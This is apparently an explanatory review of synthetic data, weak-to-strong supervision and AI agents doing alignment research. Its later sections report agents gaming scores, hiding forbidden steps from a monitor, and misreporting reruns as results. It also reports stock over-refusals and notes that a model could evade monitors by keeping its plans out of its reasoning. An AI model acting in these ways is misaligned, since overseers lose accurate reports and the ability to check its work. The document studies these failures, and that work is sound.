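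The K2-Horizon team used a related method to teach reasoning habits. The largest of the five pretraining data collections it released, at 8.37 of 21.6 terabytes, includes text that demonstrates behaviour such as planning and weighing alternatives instead of describing it.

### Where developers still need people

The K2-Horizon team's experiments suggest that web text becomes more valuable as models grow. Mathematics and sample conversations helped small models quickly, but the benefit levelled off. The team predicted that the data mixture that worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion, though only about two points behind the best. More than half of the corpus for the larger models was not synthetic.

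Human preferences also remain useful where there is no right answer to check against, as in Nvidia's reward model and DeepSeek's small set of annotations. In these cases, a model applies a limited amount of human judgement to far more examples than people could label.

Legal restrictions may also prevent developers from using a model's output. Llama 3's licence prohibited using the model's output to improve most other language models. Ai2 replaced Llama with Qwen in several of its data recipes, but Hong and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data for Ai2's Olmo 3 still included prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten several steps earlier.

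These chains are long even among open models. For four open releases, Adhikesaven and colleagues found 350 links in which developers had used a model to generate, filter or otherwise process training data, but only 28 in which one model inherited another's parameters. The most frequently used model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, appeared 70 times as a generator, filter, rewriter or judge. The real numbers are probably higher, because the researchers counted only what developers had disclosed.

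Developers of closed models disclose much less. Hong and colleagues traced 15 families of models by hand and found that reports on closed models contained more information about tests than about training data. Apple, for example, used distillation to pretrain a model for its devices but did not name the teacher model. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of their data is synthetic, so the best figures come from models whose developers disclose more, and these are usually some way behind the most capable ones.

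### How many rounds help?

Developers can repeat these methods, using each improved model to write data for the next. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. In each round, the model answered new questions with 16 principles and five sample answers in its prompt. The researchers then removed the principles and samples from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its answers, so that it would learn to answer the same way without them.

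Two of the five samples were refusals, and after three rounds, 60.4 per cent of the model's answers were stock refusals, in which it called itself an AI language model and said it lacked some ability. The researchers then made a pool of 48 samples, about half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and drew four at random each time. Five of the 48 were refusals, and the share of stock refusals in the model's answers fell to 23.4 per cent, still more than twice the share of refusals in the pool.

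With this pool, the model improved for three to five rounds, but its written answers got worse between rounds five and seven. Its multiple-choice results declined less. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model scored 40.8 per cent after one round, 43.1 after three, 45.5 after five and 44.8 after seven. Starting with questions that were easy for the model raised the seven-round score to 47.4.

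The researchers think the model became increasingly sure of its most likely words, which helps it choose one of four options but makes its written answers shorter and less varied. As a warning sign, they suggest watching the probability that the model will end its answer immediately, which jumped from 8.4 to 28.6 per cent in the fifth round of the seven-round run. However, the method divides a fixed set of questions among the rounds, so each round of a longer run has fewer new questions. Some of the decline may come from this shortage of new questions rather than from repetition.

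*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, also stopped improving after a few rounds. It uses an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build datasets, train small models on them, study the models' mistakes and revise the data. The agent aims for 40 to 60 per cent correct examples and 25 to 35 per cent "hard negatives", which look much like another example but have a different right answer. When it updates an already fine-tuned model, it adds 10 to 20 per cent of the old data so the model does not forget what it has learned.

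Llama 3.2 3B's score on school science questions rose from 5.3 to 61.3 per cent in one run, mainly because the model learned the right answer format. Training on written reasoning raised the score to 68.6 per cent, and adding traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, raised it to 72.6 per cent in the sixth round. Rounds seven to eleven all scored lower. The agent used these same scores to choose between versions, so 72.6 is probably slightly too high.

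In both experiments, much of the improvement came from outside the loop, through more varied samples in one and a stronger teacher in the other. Neither result sets a general limit on the number of useful rounds, but both suggest that a model soon gains little from training on its own output. Earlier rounds may also carry over from one release to the next. Hong and colleagues found, for example, that Ai2 had pretrained Olmo 3 partly on text from Olmo 2.

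## Can a weaker model teach a stronger one?

In most of the methods above, the teacher was at least as capable as the student, or the student learned from its own output. A company that wants its next model to surpass all its existing ones has no teacher that capable. It has to rely on weak-to-strong supervision, in which the labels come from models or staff that may already be worse at the task than the student.

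In experiments, stronger models trained on a weaker model's labels often do much better than their teacher. This is surprising because training penalises the student whenever it departs from those labels, including the wrong ones. If the teacher marks statements as true or false and gets 60 per cent of them right, a student that learned the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and also score 60 per cent.

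### Measuring the gain

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced what is now the standard experiment. The researchers, from the OpenAI alignment team led by Leike and Sutskever, wanted to study how people might supervise models far more capable than themselves. No such models existed, so they used a weak model in place of a person to supervise a stronger one.

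They first fine-tune a small model on correct answers and have it label examples it has not seen. They then fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score serves as the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

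If the teacher scores 60, the student 81 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21/30 = 0.7. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

A PGR of 0.7 may be less good in practice than it sounds. With weak supervision, this student has an error rate of 19 per cent, nearly double the ceiling model's 10 per cent. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher scores 88 and the ceiling model 90, one extra point for the student adds 0.5 to the PGR. Still, a single number is convenient to optimise, and researchers have since used AI agents to search for methods that raise it.

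### Good results on language, poor ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT‑4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, converted into yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science, ethics and the mood of a text. When GPT‑4 learned from a model at the level of GPT‑2, which dates from 2019, it typically recovered about half the gap, and larger students recovered more than smaller ones.

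On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, PGR could exceed 40 per cent when the student was only a little larger than its teacher, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent. This is the most worrying result for alignment, because reinforcement learning often relies on reward models that make this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning step, where reward hacking could make matters worse.

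### Letting the student disagree

To stop the student from copying errors, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for keeping to its own confident answers. For each batch of yes-or-no questions, the student first gives its probability that each answer is "yes". The method then rounds these probabilities to 0 or 1, choosing the cut-off so that exactly half the batch counts as "yes", because half the answers in the datasets are. The student trains towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own rounded answer:

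target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's rounded answer

The weight α starts at 0, so the student at first learns only from the teacher. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", but the teacher gives it a probability of only 0.3. The student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer.

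With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The student also copied fewer of its teacher's errors. For smaller students the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which makes sense because it relies on the student being right. If the student had given the same answer 0.2, rounding would have produced 0 and a target of 0.075, and training would have made the student more confident in a wrong answer. The method also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", so it is hard to apply to essays or computer programs.

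### Climbing in smaller steps

If large gaps between teacher and student cause trouble, a developer can put models of intermediate size between them. Model 1 labels data for model 2, model 2 labels new data for model 3, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this small-scale test of the bootstrapping plan with two intermediate models. It clearly helped in chess, where small steps had worked better than large ones, but brought only small gains on the language tasks in early experiments and none on reward modelling.

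Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a longer ladder and filtered the labels at each step. Their filter is a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer and estimates whether the answer is right. The student trains only on the labels the filter rates highest. The weakest teacher, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved just 6.9 per cent of the chess puzzles in the test, yet about 95 per cent of the labels that survived the filter were correct. The largest student had 14 billion parameters:

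| How the student learned | Puzzles solved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered labels from the weakest teacher | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered labels, using the ladder | 39.1 |
| Filtered labels from the weakest teacher | 44.1 |
| Filtered labels from an 8-billion-parameter teacher | 46.1 |
| Filtered labels, using the ladder | 48.2 |
| Correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles | 40.0 |

The ladder added about four points with the filter and one point without it. Surprisingly, filtered labels beat correct answers. The main reason seems to be that the filter picked better puzzles to learn from. When the researchers kept the filter's selection but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6, almost the same as with the teacher's own moves. The "ceiling" in these experiments is therefore the result of one way of training on correct answers, and a student can exceed it.

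The filter has to be trained on correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions could work on another, but worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Training on filtered labels also did not match training on correct answers for every family of models. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student scored 41.5 per cent on the puzzles with filtered labels and 54.5 per cent with correct answers.

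Their multiple-choice results also show how PGR can overstate a method's benefit. The teacher scored 52.6 per cent, while the 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4 per cent before seeing any labels and 87.0 per cent after training on correct answers, so the untrained student would have a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score, so their percentages are not comparable with PGR.

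### Why the student can do better

The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the right concept. A model that has read millions of product reviews can tell praise from complaint before anyone fine-tunes it, so the labels only have to show that this distinction is the relevant one. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea, in which weak labels draw out features the strong model already has.

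Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a large model on a weaker model's faulty labels made the right answers easier to read from the large model's internal activity. They first used correct answers to train a very simple classifier on that activity, and it was right 72 per cent of the time on average. After they fine-tuned the large model on the weak labels and trained the classifier again, it was right 78 per cent of the time.

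The poor results on reward modelling fit the same explanation. The conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a pretrained model may have no prominent concept of which reply a person would prefer. Training the student first on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

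The order in which a student learns things also matters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that neural networks fit simple patterns before complicated ones. For example, a teacher might label reviews as positive or negative and make mistakes on sarcasm, double negatives and some reviews for no obvious reason. The rule "praise is positive" explains most of its labels, while reproducing its errors would take many separate exceptions. The student learns the rule first, and if training stops soon enough, it never learns most of the exceptions. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

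Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly when a student gains, for a simplified kind of student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. In the basic case, its average squared error is

student's error = error it would have with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error it can represent

The student outperforms its teacher if the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent is larger than the error the student would have with perfect labels. In one example, teachers with the same average error, 5, leave the student with an error of 3 or 6. These figures would arise if each teacher's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student's error with perfect labels were 2. If the student cannot represent the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it cannot represent the smaller part, its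 error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. A developer choosing between weak teachers should therefore not simply pick the most accurate.

### When the student learns the mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested how the pattern of errors affects students by making sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. When the errors fell at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than a weak model's ordinary mistakes. The rule "long questions get the wrong label" is nearly as simple as the one the developer wants to teach. Human supervisors can also make systematic errors, such as consistently preferring replies that agree with them.

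A student model without the right background knowledge can do little to make up for poor labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem: reinforcement learning with very little data, faulty rewards, or stand-in rewards computed without correct answers. Some models improved steadily on both the training reward and new problems. Others quickly reached their highest training reward but had memorised the material. A small Llama base model failed in all three settings, but succeeded in all of them after more pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on written reasoning.

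Training for too long can make even a well-prepared student worse. When the gap between teacher and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student improve and then decline within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have given a performance gap recovered (PGR) 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. But they could find that point only by checking against correct answers, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

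Too many labels can do similar damage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses linear models in which teacher and student have the same capacity and train in the same way until they fit their data exactly. It shows that the student can still beat its teacher, typically when it gets an intermediate number of labels. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it has enough information to reproduce the teacher's noise. When the student has more capacity than its teacher, extra labels help under some conditions. The theory covers much simpler models than GPT‑4, but the paper cites a large 2025 study of distillation in language models, which also found that beyond some point, more teacher-labelled examples eliminated the student's advantage.

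### Good behaviour only where the teacher can check

An average score can hide where the student goes wrong. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for students that behave well on matters their teacher understands and badly on matters it does not. They had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless replies, and added a second objective that conflicted with the first. One version rewarded harmful choices outright, and another trained the student to be helpful as well.

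They then took the cases that the student got right without the second objective and wrong with it. Their *deception score* is the share of these cases in which a strong model trained on correct labels was confident of the right answer but the weak teacher was not. In the first set of experiments, the scores were around or above 20 per cent, and some exceeded 50 per cent with the weakest teacher. The scores rose as the gap in ability between teacher and student widened. Putting a model of intermediate ability between teacher and student lowered the scores somewhat. Using only the labels that the teacher had got right with high confidence did not help.

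The student might produce much of this pattern without any strategy, although the word "deception" suggests that it works out what its teacher does not know and takes advantage of it. A teacher's labels carry the least information where the teacher is unsure, so a competing objective has the most influence there. In the first experiments the labels were probabilities, and a label of 0.5 does not push the student towards either answer. Yang and colleagues lean towards the more worrying interpretation, partly because the score grew faster than the share of questions on which the strong model knew more than the weak one. They also saw a similar pattern without any conflicting objective, but accept that the teacher may simply have supplied more wrong labels in that case. The danger for a supervisor is much the same either way, because the failures are concentrated where the supervisor is least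 able to notice them.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for a warning sign. They started from a limit on how wrong the student can be, in terms of average squared errors:

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √disagreement between the two)²

If the teacher's error is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.01, the student's error is between (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. The student may have corrected most of its teacher's error or more than doubled it, and a developer cannot tell which from the amount of disagreement alone.

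They therefore split the disagreement into parts:

disagreement = bias² + student's variance + teacher's variance − 2 × covariance

Here *bias* is the difference between the two models' average scores, *variance* is how widely a model's scores spread, and *covariance* is how much the two models' scores rise and fall together. Osooli and colleagues measured these in eight settings, using four combinations of training methods on each of two sets of human preferences. They also measured *blind-spot deception*, the share of the student's errors in which the student was confident and the teacher was unsure. It ranged from 0.2 to 45.7 per cent.

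The student's variance tracked this share most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put the eight settings in the same order. Removing the most extreme setting lowered the correlation only to 0.89. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, because a student whose scores all lie near the middle can hardly be confidently wrong. On one of the two datasets, the setting with the highest variance did not have the most blind-spot errors. The evidence comes from only eight settings, all using Llama models, so the variance is at best an easily computed early warning, and Osooli and colleagues have not shown that reducing it would prevent the errors.

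### Telling the student about the flawed judge

Most of the methods above try to stop the student from learning its supervisor's errors. *Evaluation-conditioned training*, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, lets the student learn those errors but ties them to a description of the supervisor. During training, each request comes with a note on who is judging the answer and how reliable that judge is. When the student is deployed, the note describes an ideal judge, which did not appear in training.

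In one experiment, a model was trained to say whether a user's proposed answer to a simple sum was right. Each sum came with a note giving the suggestibility, *s*, of the judge that rewarded the model, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting one, so when *s* was above 1 it earned more by agreeing with the user's mistake. In tests with the suggestibility set to zero, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without notes. The 21.6 per cent figure is an average over nine runs, and in three of them the method failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

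In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each with a note naming its slant. When they then asked for unbiased writing, a model judge rated 64.8 per cent of the responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without notes. Training with randomly shuffled notes gave 49.4 per cent, so the extra words alone did not help. The original model, which had never trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0 per cent, although it refused requests more often. The notes therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in the even-handedness score.

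These are small tests, and the political one used closely related Claude models to write the articles and judge the results. A more basic limitation of the method is that developers can write notes only about flaws in their feedback that they already know about, such as people's preference for agreement.

### Is a weak model a good stand-in for a person?

The experiments probably make supervision look too easy in some ways. Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. The students in these experiments had no such practice at predicting small models. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the weak teacher's opinion to every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

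Pretraining may also have given the students an advantage that future models would lack, because the web contains many correct answers to simple science questions but cannot contain superhuman ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet, a 2012 system with 56.6 per cent accuracy, taught a student that reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent. The PGR was 0.42, so a student can beat its teacher even when it has not seen the task's labels in pretraining, though classifying photographs is very different from judging research that no person understands.

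In other ways, using a weak model in place of a human supervisor may make the problem look harder than it is. A person can spend a week on one hard case, ask a colleague or use an AI system to look for faults, whereas the weak model labels each example only once. Burns and colleagues present their approach as a complement to such help. They suggest checking the comparison by having people label questions outside their expertise, or by having young schoolchildren supervise a strong model.

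A real supervisor also has no ceiling model to compare with, and so cannot calculate PGR. Li and Cai prove that this can be a serious obstacle even for their simple students. They construct two situations in which the correct answers differ but each model's answers stay the same. A student is better than its teacher in one situation and worse in the other. Without correct answers, no method of telling the two situations apart can be guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin. Sometimes a modest number of correct answers is enough, so experts might do more good by carefully settling a few hundred hard cases than by quickly labelling a million.

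## Can an earlier model do the research and training for its successor?

AI agents have already done research on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on a weak model's labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do this.

### Nine agents on one problem

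The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was an older one with 0.5 billion. Both models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, the kind of task on which weak supervision had worked worst in OpenAI's experiments. The agents' only goal was to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR).

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days. Each had its own isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the right answers and returned a score. After 800 combined hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, almost as good as training on correct labels. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

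The conditions of the comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. A test is no longer held out if a researcher can check hundreds of versions against it and keep the best, and Wen and colleagues accept that theirs had in effect become tuning data.

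The results on other subjects are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

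People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a little less than three times the human score. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing hurt results, because it led agents to start full training runs before they had tried a small experiment.

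### Correcting the teacher's labels

One of the agents' methods, "EM posterior", reached a PGR of 0.78 by correcting the teacher's labels before the student learned from them. It first prompts the strong model, before any training, to pick the better of two replies. It does this several times, varying the wording and the order of the replies, and turns the answers into a probability.

The method then estimates how often the teacher is right on each kind of question. It has no correct answers, so it relies on signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction changes with the wording. It then combines the teacher's prediction with the strong model's using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

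Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right about 60 per cent of the time on questions like this one, the new probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

and the corrected label favours A. If the teacher were right 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation would give 0.31, and the label would still favour B.

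The student trains on the corrected labels. Its predictions should now be better than the untrained model's, so the method uses them to estimate the teacher's reliability again and correct the labels a second time. This depends on the strong model's initial predictions being reasonable. If they are consistently wrong about something, the method will treat the teacher's correct labels as errors.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its own data on which replies people find helpful. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the first step, where the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. This fits the explanation Burns and colleagues gave for their poor results on preferences. But this was only one attempt, in which the researchers asked the model for a one-letter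 answer without letting it reason first. They also did not try the method that had scored 0.97.

### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which language model had written each program and which models tended to be right.

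Some agents extracted answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Others ran the same training method with many random starting values, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. Running a program to see whether it works would be sensible in ordinary engineering, but it counts as cheating here because the weak teacher stands in for a person judging work that nobody can check that way.

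### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a larger study with stricter rules. Each team of five agents, now based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train one kind of bad behaviour out of a small open model. The ten kinds included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training.

Four other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each agent in the team then chose an idea and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any that used test data or copied answers from the agent or any larger model. Approved code trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the whole team to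 see, and the agent began again. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of safety gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half its gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards all-round improvement. For example, shares of 80, 80 and 10 per cent have an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. If a method brought no improvement on just one of the tests, it scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

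The best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy, the lowest result, and 96 per cent for reward hacking, the highest. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on another test the agents did not know about. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Using several tests was essential. One team that had only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test, but the same method barely improved results on a second test and worsened them on a third. Three teams that worked on jailbreaks with one test each also had almost no average improvement on other tests. Even with several tests, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. In simulated conversations about deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the top-ranked method.

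### The human baseline

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each winning agent method was typically the best of about 150 attempts. Several human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's other abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. Chen and colleagues therefore do not present this as a direct contest. Anthropic highlights that on deception the agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20 per cent. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20 per cent.

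The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used to train the models. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. People could run many such searches and spend their own time on the results.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference over 30 runs. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents settled on similar methods within about 20 attempts. Different starting points had helped a great deal in April. The later agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may already have given them the ideas that people would have suggested.

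### Cheating under closer watch

After the August runs, a monitor read the agents' full work, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, the agent built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard by chance, but the researchers did not report any method from a cheating attempt.

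This is much better than in April, and the separate scoring and the hidden test probably explain much of the improvement. But the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. A later model that kept its plans out of its reasoning could cheat more often and still have a lower measured rate.

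### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In most of the August experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained. In OpenAI's best-known production example, a stronger model also trained a weaker one. In July 2026, the company's GPT‑5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, after a researcher gave it a short, rather vague instruction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI employee Jason Liu later clarified that Sol had mostly adapted the settings from its own post-training and run the job, which would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two more weeks. Sol saved the researchers time, but it did not have to work out how to train a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

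Bootstrapping instead needs a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a difference of roughly seven weeks at the recent rate of progress.

Sonnet 5 worked on a *checkpoint* of Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had been through an initial stage of supervised training that included some data on good behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the data for the next stage, because the researchers fixed the training method so that each trial would be quick and use little compute.

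The researchers scored each attempt with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model plays out difficult conversations with the model under test and a judge rates its behaviour. The audit covered ten kinds of failure, since fixing one can make another worse. They rejected any attempt that made the model significantly worse on any of the ten, and any that made it refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested.

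In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of data. The best had around 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65 per cent of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect audit. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, had closed 72 per cent.

Sonnet 5's solution used far fewer examples than other alignment work. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for its alignment, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. That figure is misleading as a measure of the work saved, because Anthropic's procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do, while Sonnet 5 had to improve ten scores on a model that had already learned something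 about good behaviour.

### How much of the gap did it really close?

The 65 per cent figure comes from the same audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. In the experiments on small models, Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from the agents and used Petri only after choosing the winners. They report no such hidden test for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. As an invented example, suppose Sonnet 5 had made 50 equally good datasets, and each audit score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score would, on average, be almost 7 points too high. The inflation would be smaller if some datasets were clearly better than others. But an error of 7 points would be as large as the gap between the checkpoint's 65 per cent and the released model's 72, so the closeness of those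 scores is weak evidence that the two perform similarly. A fresh audit of the winning version, with scenarios that played no part in the search, would give a fairer comparison.

The choice of ten failures is another limitation. Chen and colleagues say the audit covered the same ten as the rest of their study, but they give a different list for their joint audits. That list includes deception, sycophancy, misinformation, self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, but not reward hacking, power-seeking or prompt injection. If the Opus 4.8 audit used this list, it left out several of the failures that matter most in a model that will do research with access to a company's computers.

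Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer would need to know this, because training a model to finish difficult tasks can reward the shortcuts that alignment training is meant to discourage.

Two similar week-long runs on other companies' models show how much the results depend on the rules for rejecting attempts. Agents working on GLM‑4‑32B, a Chinese open model, produced a version that closed 48 per cent of the gap, but partly by refusing harmless requests. The best version that passed every check closed only 22 per cent. Of the 73 versions the researchers rejected in this run, 69 refused too much. The researchers had prepared for this problem, but their checks would have missed a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

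On the other hand, Sonnet 5 might have done better if it had been able to change the training method too. In an experiment on sycophancy in a small model, agents closed 26 per cent of the gap when they could choose any method, and 4.5 per cent when they could write any data they liked but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The test is good evidence that a slightly weaker model can find useful alignment data for a stronger one, quickly and with very little human labour. But people still chose the failures, set up the audit and decided which side effects were unacceptable. Sonnet 5 did not have to judge whether the resulting model was safe to release, and seven weeks of progress is small compared with the jumps Pachocki expects.

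### Research without a ready-made score

Agents do less well when a project requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent discovery they had never seen. In this training technique, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which humans had developed.

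Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the share fell to 15 per cent. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods that Sol had already learned.

Both agents then made their work look better than it was. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described their methods at length while barely acknowledging the earlier work those methods built on.

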